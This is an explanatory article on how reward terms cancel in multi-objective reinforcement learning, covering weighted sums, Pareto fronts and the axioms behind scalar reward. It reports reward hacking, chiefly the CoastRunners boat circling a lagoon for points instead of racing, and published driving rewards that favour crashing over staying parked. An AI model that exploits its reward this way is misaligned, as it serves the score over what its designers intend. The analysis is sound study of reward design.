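# Cancellation between reward terms in multi-objective reinforcement learning

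## What does it mean for reward terms to cancel?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. The system observes its situation, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation, repeating this until the task ends. One complete run is called an episode. The policy is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each situation, and the return is the total reward over an episode, sometimes with later rewards counting for less. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, give the standard goal of training, which is to find the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average return over all possible chance outcomes, weighted by their probability. When the system is a language model, the situation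 is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a small piece of text, and the reward often arrives only once, when the response is complete.

Designers usually want an agent to meet several goals. A robot should do its task, but it should also move smoothly and not waste energy. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) addresses the conflict between task rewards and terms that push the robot towards realistic movement. One of its test tasks, a running humanoid, has separate objectives for gait length, energy use, arm span and the height of the body. Language models are also trained towards several goals. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models to call outside software tools and score each response on whether the call is correct, whether the output follows the required format, and how long the preceding reasoning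 is.

Each such component is a reward term. Training, however, needs a single number to maximise, so the designer also needs a rule that turns several terms into one. That rule is the aggregation. By far the simplest is the weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation, which multiplies each term by a fixed weight and adds the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Training maximises R = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, where r₁ to rₙ are the reward terms and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. A penalty is a term with negative values. Because the terms are combined only by adding them, a rise in one can offset a fall in another. This is called cancellation, and the combined score then does not show the fall.

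### A delivery robot and a vase

Take a robot that delivers parcels inside a building. It earns 1 for each parcel and loses w for each vase that it breaks on the way. In the notation above, r₁ is the number of parcels, r₂ is minus the number of broken vases, w₁ is 1 and w₂ is w. Suppose that the robot can follow one of two policies. The careful policy delivers 8 parcels in a shift and breaks nothing. The hasty policy cuts corners, delivers 11 parcels and breaks one vase. Their returns are:

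- careful: 8 − (0 × w) = 8
- hasty: 11 − (1 × w) = 11 − w

The hasty policy scores higher when 11 − w > 8, that is, when w < 3. The two policies tie at w = 3, and the careful policy scores higher when w > 3.

Now suppose the designer sets w = 2. The penalty works as written, and the hasty robot loses 2 points for its broken vase. But it gains 3 points from the extra parcels, so it scores 9 against the careful robot's 8, and training settles on the policy that breaks vases. A robot that delivers 9 parcels and breaks nothing also scores 9, as does one that delivers 13 parcels and breaks two vases, so the total alone cannot distinguish these three outcomes. For this reason, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend that an evaluation keep a separate total for every term. In this example, that means reporting 8 parcels and no broken vases for the careful robot, and 11 parcels and one broken vase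 for the hasty one, whatever single number the training used.

The threshold of 3 applies only to this pair of policies. If the hasty robot breaks a vase only on every second shift, its expected return is 11 − w/2, and the hasty policy wins for any w below 6. If the robot later discovers a route on which it delivers 14 parcels while breaking one vase per shift, w must also exceed 6 for the careful policy to be better. A designer who sets w = 4 to rule out the original shortcut therefore leaves both of the others with higher returns than the careful policy. This is a problem because the designer fixes the weights before training, when the system has not yet found its shortcuts.

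### Weights as exchange rates

The weight w sets how much of one term offsets a unit of another. With w = 2, the penalty for one broken vase cancels the reward from two parcels. In general, a unit of r₂ counts as much as w₂/w₁ units of r₁. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the ranking of policies.

A designer who uses a weighted sum therefore always sets an exchange rate between the terms. Leaving vases out of the reward gives them a weight of zero. Setting all weights to 1 sets a rate that depends on the units in which the designer measured each term, even though equal weights can look neutral. For example, Xu and colleagues use a correctness term that runs from −3 to 3 and a length term that rises with the number of words of reasoning until it reaches 1 at 512 words. They weight the terms equally unless they state otherwise. Under a plain weighted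 sum, which is one of the baselines in their comparison, 512 words of reasoning thus offset one point of correctness, a sixth of that term's range. This exchange rate may be sensible, but it results from the two scales and the default weights, and readers have to calculate it themselves.

Sometimes the hidden price is startling. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recovers the exchange rates implicit in published reward functions for self-driving cars by means of an indifference point. The method compares three outcomes: a successful drive, a crash, and a car that stays where it is. It then looks for the mixture of successes and crashes whose average return exactly equals the return from staying put. Let p be the share of successful drives in that mixture, and write G for the return of each outcome. The equation to solve for p is:

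p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(idle)

One of the reward functions values driving and not driving equally when the car completes one successful drive for every three crashes. At any better ratio, it ranks driving above not driving. If a successful trip is 1 km and each crash happens halfway through a trip, a car at this break-even point travels about 0.83 km per collision. Probably no one would have approved this figure if the design document had stated it directly, but the document gave only the reward weights.

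Pareto dominance compares policies term by term, without assigning weights to the terms. Under the standard definition, which Xu and colleagues use, one outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every term and strictly better on at least one. A gain on one term therefore can't make up for a loss on another, so the rule often doesn't rank two policies. The hasty robot does better on parcels and the careful robot does better on vases, so neither dominates, and choosing between them requires a judgement about what a vase is worth.

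### Three places where cancellation occurs

The vase example shows cancellation between terms, where the reward for extra parcels offsets the loss from a broken vase. Gains can also offset losses when a return adds up rewards over the time steps of an episode. The same can happen when the expectation averages over episodes, or over prompts in the case of a language model.

Cancellation within one term needs no second objective at all. Suppose the designer allows the robot one broken vase per shift and checks the average. The robot breaks two vases on Monday and none on Tuesday, so Monday's excess of one and Tuesday's margin of one add up to zero, and the average meets the limit exactly. The same can happen between two moments of a single shift, or between two prompts, when a very cautious answer to one question makes up for a dangerous answer to another. It does require a term that gives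 credit for over-compliance, meaning behaviour that stays further inside a limit than the limit requires. A bare count of broken vases gives no such credit, as it never drops below zero, and a clean Tuesday cannot subtract anything from Monday's count. (Tuesday's parcels can still pay for Monday's vases, but then the cancellation is between terms again.)

The last place where reward terms can cancel is inside the training update, the step in which the learning algorithm adjusts the policy. Many algorithms base this adjustment on the advantage rather than directly on the reward. The advantage measures how much better an action or a response did than the average for its situation. A positive advantage makes the behaviour more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a stronger adjustment. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a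 common method for language models, the model produces several responses to the same prompt. The advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *GD$^2$PO*).

An advantage is relative, so a positive one does not mean the behaviour was good. *RLP* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning during language model pretraining, gives an example with four samples that all have negative rewards. Some still receive a positive advantage, but only because they did less harm than the others.

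In the robot example, the signals cancel when w = 3 and the algorithm compares one careful shift with one hasty shift. The average on parcels is 9.5, and the hasty shift is 1.5 above it. The average vase penalty is 1.5 and the hasty shift's penalty is 3, so its vase reward is 1.5 below average. These two differences add up to zero, as do the careful shift's, which have the opposite signs. The update therefore leaves the policy unchanged, although the two shifts held clear information about both speed and breakage.

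In an example this small, the arithmetic is the same as for the tie between the two policies at w = 3, but the consequences differ. Cancellation between terms affects which policy has the highest score, so longer training does not remove it. When cancellation happens inside the update, it affects how much the algorithm learns from a given batch of experience, and it can slow or distort learning even if the designer is satisfied with the exchange rate.

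### Names in the literature

The terminology for cancellation between reward terms is not settled. Papers use several names for the same concept and, worse, similar names for different concepts.

Reward terms cancel when strong performance on one objective, such as correctness, offsets a serious failure on another, such as safety or formatting. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) calls this "constraint neglect". Older work on multi-objective problems tends to call it compensation or a trade-off.

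Cancellation within one term has two names. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call it safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, a paper on language models, because safe responses to some prompts make up for unsafe responses to others. In the theory of constrained MDPs, which are decision problems with limits on the expected totals of certain quantities, it is called error cancellations. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, use the phrase for an algorithm that violates a constraint in one training episode and makes up for it by being stricter than necessary in the next, and they credit Efroni and colleagues (2020) with pointing out the problem. The "error" is the policy's shortfall or violation in an episode, not a measurement error. The phrase is now standard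 enough that *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) uses it without much explanation, and it is the source of the title of *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

Liu and colleagues use "advantage cancellation" for cases in the training update where a response has a positive advantage on one term and a negative advantage on another, and the two offset each other in the sum. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes much the same problem as "gradient conflict", where the gradient is the direction in which an update moves the policy. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "reward cancellation" refers to a bonus that every correct answer in a group receives equally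 and that normalisation then removes from the update, rather than to cancellation between reward terms.

"Cancellation" can also refer to something beneficial. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) uses the word for what happens to text that good and bad responses to a prompt share. Updates that make this text more likely roughly cancel those that make it less likely, leaving the part of the update that separates good responses from bad ones. This filters out noise and does not involve a gain in one reward term offsetting a loss in another.

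These categories overlap somewhat. For instance, Montero and colleagues trace constraint neglect partly to a method that normalises each term and then averages them, and that averaging is a step in computing the update. When a case fits two categories, it helps to ask whether the complaint is that training produces a bad policy or that the agent learns too little from its data.

### When cancellation is what the designer wants

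A designer who combines several reward terms nearly always wants some cancellation. If the robot could deliver three more parcels by using slightly more battery charge, most owners would want it to, but an aggregation that forbade any loss on any term would prevent this. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that much of the work of applying reinforcement learning to real systems goes into deciding how to trade one objective against another.

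They also varied the weight α on safety constraints in four simulated control tasks, from swinging up a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. The policies were trained on the mixture (1 − α) × (task reward) + α × (number of safety constraints satisfied). One more satisfied constraint at a given time step is therefore worth α/(1 − α) units of task reward, which is 1 unit at α = 0.5 and 9 units at α = 0.9. As α rose, the trained policies soon began to take the constraints into account. But too much weight on the constraints quickly damaged task performance, so a designer cannot simply make every penalty enormous.

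Whether the hasty robot has learned the wrong thing depends on the vases. If they are cheap stock and replacing one costs about what two deliveries bring in, then w = 2 is the right weight and the hasty policy is correct. If they belong to a customer who would not give up a vase for any number of delivered parcels, the designer would reject the trade, and the fault is in the reward that permits it. The returns are 8 and 9 in both cases. The designer often does not know in advance which case applies. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that the owners of a system frequently lack a clear picture of what they want to optimise, and tend to discover the other quantities they care about only after training a system on the first one.

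## Which preferences can a weighted sum express, and which can it not?

A weighted sum can express any preference that trades off the reward terms at fixed rates. Many reasonable preferences have no such fixed rates, and for some of them, no set of weights makes the desired policy score highest.

Suppose the delivery robot serves a building with two floors, and the two reward terms count the parcels delivered to each. Under policy A the robot spends the whole shift on the lower floor and delivers 10 parcels there and none upstairs, which is a score of (10, 0). Policy C is the reverse, (0, 10). Under policy B the robot moves between the floors, loses time waiting for the lift and scores (4, 4). Only the ratio of the weights matters, so let them add up to 1, with w on the lower floor and 1 − w on the upper. The weighted sums are:

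- A: 10w
- B: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4
- C: 10(1 − w)

No value of w from 0 to 1 makes B the best policy, because B always scores 4, while A scores at least 5 when w is 0.5 or more and C scores at least 5 when w is 0.5 or less. But neither A nor C dominates B, because A delivers less than B to the upper floor and C delivers less than B to the lower one. All three policies lie on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

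### Why some policies have no weights

A graph with the first score on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis shows why. Outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the exchange rate sets its slope. Maximising the weighted sum means sliding this line outwards until it touches the last available point. The straight line from A to C runs through (5, 5), and B lies below it. Whatever its slope, the sliding line therefore passes B before it reaches the last of the three points. If the lift were faster and B scored (6, 6), B would lie above the line from A to C, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

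The same holds for fronts with many points. Where the front bulges outwards, each point is the last one that some line touches. Where it bends inwards, the sliding line stops only at points on either side of the dent. Das and Dennis (1997) gave a geometrical argument for this in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. They described it as already well known that weighted sums reach every part of the front only when the front is convex, meaning that it has no dents. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) made the same criticism for reinforcement learning in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, and published three test problems with known fronts.

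A dent will probably look like a tuning problem to the designer. The robot serves only the upper floor when w is slightly below 0.5 and only the lower floor when w is slightly above it. No setting in between gives balanced service, so adjusting the weights more finely doesn't help.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the number of steps needed to reach it. More distant treasures are worth more, and the front in their version bends inwards. They trained agents with 11 sets of weights, for 400,000 steps each, and averaged the results over ten trials. They compared the weighted sum with Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once and needs no weights. They also tried Chebyshev scalarisation, which picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall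 from an ideal point is smallest. (With equal weights and an ideal point of (10, 10), that shortfall is 5 for A and C but 3 for B, so this rule selects B.)

Across this problem and a second one, Shah and Jeewa conclude that both scalarisation rules often lost solutions they had found during training and favoured certain regions of the front. On Deep Sea Treasure, however, all three methods reached a similar hypervolume, which is the area their solutions cover together, measured from a fixed reference point, though Pareto Q-learning reached it much faster. This is weaker support than the geometry might suggest, but a few extreme solutions can cover most of that area, so hypervolume is not a sensitive test for missing policies in a dent.

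### Averages and single episodes

The robot could also flip a coin before each shift and follow A on heads and C on tails. Its average score is then (5, 5), which beats B's (4, 4) on both terms. But on every shift, one floor gets 10 parcels and the other gets none.

The coin flip has a weighted sum of 0.5 × 10w + 0.5 × 10(1 − w) = 5, whatever w is. B scores 4, so every weighted sum ranks the coin flip above B. If the owner cares only about averages over many shifts, this ranking is correct, and nothing is lost by missing B. Once the robot may randomise, B is no longer on the Pareto front of average outcomes, because the coin flip averages 5 on each objective and B only 4. That weighted sums miss policies like B therefore matters mainly to someone who cares what happens on each shift, or who can't allow the robot to randomise.

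No weighted sum makes the coin flip between A and C the unique best choice either. At w = 0.5, A, C and every mixture of them get the same score, and at any other weight A or C alone scores highest. An owner who wants balanced averages may therefore get them only by chance.

Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, separate these two aims by when the agent applies a utility function, the rule that turns several scores into one value. Scalarised expected return applies the function to the average scores, while expected scalarised return applies it to each episode's scores and then averages the results. If the utility is the smaller of the two scores, the coin flip is worth 5 by the first method, since both averages are 5, and 0 by the second, since the smaller score is 0 on every shift. B is worth 4 by both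 methods. A weighted sum always gives the same value by both methods, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a designer who uses one can't state a preference between balance on average and balance in every episode.

Balancing the rewards in every episode also requires memory. In an example from Vamplew and Foale, the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses which of the same two rewards to receive next. An agent that remembers the first reward can choose the other one and always finish with (4, 4). An agent that sees only its current situation ends half of its episodes with (8, 0) or (0, 8), so the smaller score averages 2 instead of 4. With equal weights, all of these totals have the same weighted sum, so training doesn't favor the balanced one.

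### The dispute over scalar reward

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning needs only a single-number, or scalar, reward. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of such a reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that reward maximisation is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They accepted that an agent may have several objectives, but held that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them, and that methods for maximising one cumulative reward are the more general solution.

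In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that using a scalar reward limits what an agent can learn. Weighted combinations miss policies that lie in a dent in the Pareto front, and no scalar can represent some preferences, such as a strict order of priority among objectives. They also reject the claim that scalar reward is the general case, since a problem with one reward is a special case of a problem with several. They agree that a scalar reward is enough for some of the abilities on the original list, such as knowledge and imitation.

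They also argue that separate estimates help when preferences change. Suppose the delivery robot's owner decides that a broken vase should offset 5 parcels instead of 2. An agent that has learned separate estimates for parcels and vases can recalculate at once. The hasty policy is now worth 11 − 5 = 6 and the careful one is still worth 8, so the agent switches to the careful policy. An agent that has only ever received the combined reward can't separate its old total into parcels and vases, so it has to learn from new experience.

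A defender of scalar reward can answer that an agent may develop separate internal signals by itself. For example, evolution selects only for reproduction, but it has produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it is more practical to build in separate rewards from the start.

The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a later post on an online AI safety forum, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Sutton once told them "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Their proposal also ends in a single number, because the agent applies a utility function to its separate rewards before it acts, but this happens inside the agent, where the separate values remain available. In *Why Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning?*, Roijers, Whiteson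 and colleagues take a similar middle position. They accept that the value a user gets from a policy is scalar, but argue that it is sometimes impossible or undesirable to fix the formula for combining the rewards before the agent learns.

A scalar reward does not have to be a weighted sum. For example, the designer could give the robot no reward during the shift and then, at the end, a reward equal to the smaller of its two parcel counts. B would receive 4, while A, C and the coin flip would receive 0. This reward captures the preference that no weights can express.

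Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge this option but list its drawbacks. Feedback arrives only at the end of the episode, which slows learning, and the agent must keep track of its running totals. It can also pursue balance only within each episode, not on average across episodes. Vamplew and Foale's 2026 paper adds a drawback that their own multi-objective agents share. If the best action depends on the rewards so far, the agent must keep receiving rewards after training. A robot trained with motion capture sensors or thermal cameras may not have them where it works.

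They suggest using a learned model to estimate the missing rewards, but this can change which policy is best. In the example above, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), whichever reward the agent actually received, so the agent's average utility would fall back to 2. If another route gave (3, 3) every time, that route would be better for this agent, but not for one that could see its rewards. A weighted sum avoids this problem because the agent's best action never depends on past rewards that aren't reflected in its current situation.

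### The axioms behind a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what preferences must look like for a single reward to capture them. They start from preferences over histories, which are records of what the agent observed and did, and over lotteries that produce different histories with given probabilities. Their result requires five axioms, the first four of which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic theory of rational choice:

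- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
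- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on that step.

The first four axioms hold if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all the lotteries correctly. That is enough for a single reward, but calculating it may require the whole history. Adding the fifth gives a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step. If t is a step and h is the history that follows it, the utility then has the form

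u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r is the reward and γ is the discount applied to everything after that step.

The axioms show that the examples so far fail for different reasons. An owner who wants balance on every shift values a shift by its smaller parcel count. These preferences satisfy the first four axioms but not the fifth. At the start of a shift, a plan that delivers (4, 0) and one that delivers (0, 4) are equally good, since each leaves a floor with nothing. If the first step has already delivered (4, 0), the same plans lead to totals of (8, 0) and (4, 4), which are worth 0 and 4. No factor γ turns a difference of 0 into a difference of 4. This problem disappears if the reward can depend on the running totals. Bowling and colleagues likewise recommend adding the missing information to the state for an agent that wants to avoid variable returns.

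An owner who wants balance on average violates independence, and memory doesn't help. This owner finds A and C equally bad, since each averages 0 on one floor. Independence then requires that a half-and-half mixture of A and C be no better than C alone. But the owner clearly prefers this mixture, the coin flip, because the smaller of its two averages is 5, so no single reward can express the owner's preference.

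An absolute priority violates continuity. Suppose an owner would never accept a broken vase in return for parcels, and ranks three outcomes from best to worst: 11 parcels with no breakage, 8 parcels with no breakage, and 11 parcels with one broken vase. Continuity requires a probability p at which a gamble between the best outcome (with probability p) and the worst (with probability 1 − p) is exactly as good as the middle outcome for certain. If p is below 1, the gamble risks a vase, so the owner rejects it. If p is 1, the gamble always gives the best outcome, so the owner prefers it. No value of p makes the two options equally good.

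This is the same test as the indifference point for driving rewards in the previous section, and a weighted sum always passes it. With a weight of w on vases, the gamble is worth 11 − w(1 − p), which equals 8 when 1 − p = 3/w. At w = 4 the break-even risk of a broken vase is 75%, and at w = 100 it is 3%. A larger weight lowers the break-even risk, but no finite weight brings it to zero.

Bowling and colleagues note that Hausner (1953) dropped the continuity axiom to extend utility theory to several dimensions. Their own worked examples of broken axioms involve constrained MDPs, which can violate both independence and continuity.

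### When the reward must be Markov

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They assume that an agent has several reward functions and a rule that ranks all of its policies by their expected returns on each, and they ask when a single Markov reward gives the same ranking in the same environment. They prove that if any such reward exists, some weighted sum of the original rewards also gives that ranking. A designer who wants a Markov reward and a ranking that depends only on the expected returns therefore needs to consider only weighted sums.

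The rough argument considers an agent that randomises between two policies at the start of an episode. Each of its expected returns, including the return on the single reward, is the average of the two policies' returns, weighted by the probability of choosing each policy. If the ranking depends only on the original returns, the single return must be a function of them, and a function that preserves all such averages is linear.

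Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules: giving the rewards a strict order of priority, ranking policies by their worst return, counting how many returns reach a threshold, and maximising one return subject to a minimum on another. No Markov reward reproduces any of these rules, except in degenerate cases, such as when every policy already meets the minimum.

Skalse and Abate point out that their theorem resembles a result in social choice theory that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each member of a group has a utility function, that the group has one too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi's result covers all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. Skalse and Abate's theorem needs a separate proof because it covers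 infinitely many possible histories and only the lotteries that some policy can produce.

The theorem depends on a strict definition of a task, in which the reward must rank every pair of policies correctly, not just put the best one first. Skalse and Abate find that some Markov reward can always make a single chosen policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and does not change over time. They prefer the stricter definition because training on hard problems rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training produces.

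In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight on vases gives the weighted sum the same best policy as a strict priority on not breaking them. But how large the weight must be depends on which shortcuts exist, and the weighted sum can still rank one suboptimal policy above another that breaks fewer vases.

### The case for exchange rates

Few people would want an agent to follow an absolute priority literally. Suppose that delivering 8 parcels in a shift carries a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a vase, and that staying in the charging dock carries none. An agent that gives vases strict priority stays in the dock. If it had to leave, it would give up any number of parcels to reduce the risk from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,001. Parcels would almost never affect its decisions, because two policies rarely carry exactly the same risk.

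With a weight of 1,000, the same shift is worth 8 − 0.001 parcels, so the robot sets off. It would still refuse to break a vase for certain in return for 999 parcels. This is probably much closer to what an owner means by "never break a vase", since anyone who lets a robot into a room with vases has already accepted some risk. Continuity formalises this by ruling out any loss so bad that the agent would refuse to risk it for an ordinary gain, however small the probability.

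A fixed exchange rate also avoids waste. Suppose the robot gives up 5 parcels in one corridor to reduce the expected number of broken vases by 0.01, but refuses to give up 1 parcel in another corridor to reduce it by 0.1. If it reversed both decisions, it would deliver 4 more parcels and break 0.09 fewer vases on average. More generally, when an agent can randomise and the owner cares only about averages, every policy on the Pareto front maximises the weighted sum for some set of weights, though some of the weights may be zero. An agent that wastes nothing therefore behaves as if it had exchange rates, even if nobody specified them.

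Some values may have no exchange rate at all, rather than an infinite one. Bowling and colleagues mention work on whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared, and versions of the theory that drop the completeness assumption for this reason. Many people's preferences do seem to be like this, but that gives the designer little guidance, because the robot still has to choose a route and its choices will imply some range of rates.

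The argument supports having exchange rates but does not show that the chosen rates are right. A weight of 2 and a weight of 1,000 both satisfy all five axioms. Vamplew and colleagues doubt that people can specify the right rewards on the first attempt, and point out that the engineers of a self-driving car are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers. A designer can at least check what trade-offs a weight implies.

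*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains language models to answer questions by searching for documents. Its reward is a score for the accuracy of the answer plus 0.25 times a bonus for progress in retrieval. The score and the bonus both run from 0 to 1, so an answer that scores 1 always outranks one that scores 0, but the bonus can reverse differences smaller than 0.25. For example, an answer that scores 0.6 with a full bonus gets 0.85, ahead of one that scores 0.8 with no bonus. Before training on this reward, the researchers applied several candidate weights to 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often each weight reversed the original ranking.

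The argument also doesn't show that the terms measure what the designer cares about. Suppose that a broken vase is as bad as losing 4 parcels and that the designer sets w = 4. The careful policy should then score 8 and the hasty policy 7. But if the robot's sensor registers only half of the breakages, the hasty policy receives an average of 11 − 4 × 0.5 = 9, and training selects it.

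## What do trained systems do when one term can pay for another?

Training tends to teach a system to give up some of one reward term for more of another, as long as the trade raises the total reward. In the vase example, the robot chose between a few fixed policies. Most policies can also vary by small degrees, such as driving slightly faster, and the weights then determine how far the trade goes.

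### How far the exchange goes

Suppose the delivery robot can choose its speed, s. It delivers 4s parcels per shift and breaks s²/4 vases on average, so breakages rise faster than deliveries. With a weight of w on vases, its expected return is

4s − w × s²/4

At speed s, a small increase adds parcels at a rate of 4 per unit of speed and penalties at a rate of ws/2. Going faster raises the return until these rates are equal, so the return peaks at s = 8/w. More generally, when reward terms change smoothly, a small change to the best policy gains as much on some terms, after weighting, as it loses on the others.

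At w = 4 the best speed is 2, and the robot delivers 8 parcels and breaks one vase per shift. At w = 8 the best speed is 1, and it delivers 4 parcels per shift and breaks one vase every four shifts on average. The weight only sets the penalty for each broken vase, and no finite weight brings breakages to zero, because at very low speeds a little more speed still adds parcels and almost no breakage.

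That number also depends on what the robot can do. Suppose better route planning lets it deliver 8 parcels per unit of speed instead of 4. At w = 4, its best speed rises from 2 to 4, and it breaks four vases per shift instead of one. The penalty is unchanged, but each unit of speed now earns twice as much reward, which makes more breakage worthwhile.

The analysis so far describes the policy with the highest total reward, which training may never reach. Learning algorithms usually change a policy in small steps, each in the direction that seems to raise the total fastest, so the terms that are easiest to improve improve first. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of training language models on one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) observes that correctness is rarely the easiest term to improve. A model can learn to produce well-formed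 search requests long before it learns to answer hard questions. If training stops early, or reaches a policy that every small change makes worse, the system keeps the easy gains without the hard ones. A bad final policy therefore doesn't prove that the policy has the highest total reward.

### Penalties with a ceiling

A fixed penalty can't outweigh a reward that a robot can go on collecting without limit. Suppose a vase blocks a shortcut. The robot breaks it once, loses w, and from then on delivers c extra parcels every hour. After n hours it has gained cn − w, so it comes out ahead once n exceeds w/c. With w = 2 and c = 1, it breaks even after two hours. Raising w to 20 delays that to twenty hours, but a robot that runs for a week still gains far more than it loses.

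Discounting limits the total gain from the shortcut. If each hour counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, one extra parcel per hour is worth at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 parcels in total, so a one-time penalty above 100 rules out the shortcut. But to set that penalty, the designer has to know in advance how much the robot could gain from a violation the robot has not yet discovered. A penalty that recurs for as long as the violation lasts grows along with the reward, but an agent can learn to end the episode early to avoid it.

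Fixed penalties are common in research on self-driving cars. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the simplest safety term is a negative reward if the car collides and zero otherwise. A light bump then gets the same penalty as a high-speed crash, and a near miss gets none. One remedy the review mentions is to make the penalty depend on the car's speed at impact.

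A cap on a penalty has a similar effect. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reproduces a reward that penalises the angle between the car's heading and its planned path. When the car is following a lane, this penalty reaches its maximum at 10 degrees, so turning further away doesn't increase it. Beyond 10 degrees, if a larger angle improves another term even slightly, it can raise the total reward.

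### The CoastRunners boat

The best-known case of an uncapped reward comes from the video game CoastRunners, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* described in 2016. Most people understand the aim of the game as finishing a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. Its agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same targets whenever they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire, went backwards and never completed the race, yet Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) reports that it scored about 20% higher than human players.

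Finishing the race had a weight of zero, so even one target could make up for not finishing. A bonus for finishing would have helped only if it was larger than all the reward the boat could collect in the lagoon before the episode ended.

Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent towards its goal. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. Ignoring discounting, a potential-based reward equals the change in some measure of the agent's situation, such as its distance along the course. If the boat gained a point for each metre forwards and lost a point for each metre backwards, it would gain nothing overall from a full circle.

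The cause is unusually clear here because the score counted only the targets and the agent maximised the score. But one agent in one game can't show how often training leads agents to exploit such loopholes.

### Which crashes do published driving rewards permit?

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* looks for bad trade-offs in reward functions without training any systems. It collects 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examines ten of them in detail. For nine of the ten, the researchers could estimate the return from a trip that ends in a crash halfway and the return from leaving the car parked. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher return, although almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash.

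One of the seven comes from a roundabout task. The car's reward at each time step is its speed in metres per second minus 0.1, and there are ten steps per second. A collision subtracts 10, and leaving the lane just before it subtracts another 1. At 5 metres per second the car gains 4.9 per step, so it makes up for both penalties in less than a quarter of a second. On a 125-metre route, a car that crashes halfway has a return of 601.5, and a parked car has a return of −50.

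The reward still discourages crashing. A successful trip on the same route earns 1,225 points, and crashing halfway reduces that total by 623.5. Only 11 of those points come from the penalties. The rest is reward the car would have earned on the second half of the route. The car therefore has a strong incentive to avoid crashes early in the trip but a weak one near the end, when it has little left to earn. It also never has a reason to stay parked, however likely a crash is.

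The two remaining reward functions do rank the parked car above the crash, which leaves the question of how much risk they permit. The indifference point, which the first section introduced, answers this. In a task where the car crosses an intersection, the estimated returns are 0.8 for success, −1 for staying parked and −10.1 for a crash. Solving

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

gives p ≈ 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long and the researchers count half a crossing for the crash itself, so at this point the car travels about 0.11 km per collision. The same calculation gives 1.02 km for the other reward function. (The 0.83 km in the first section comes from an invented example in the paper, not from a published reward.)

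For comparison, the researchers estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 crash. Even under the stricter of the two reward functions, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as those drivers earns more reward by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where standards for real roads don't apply.

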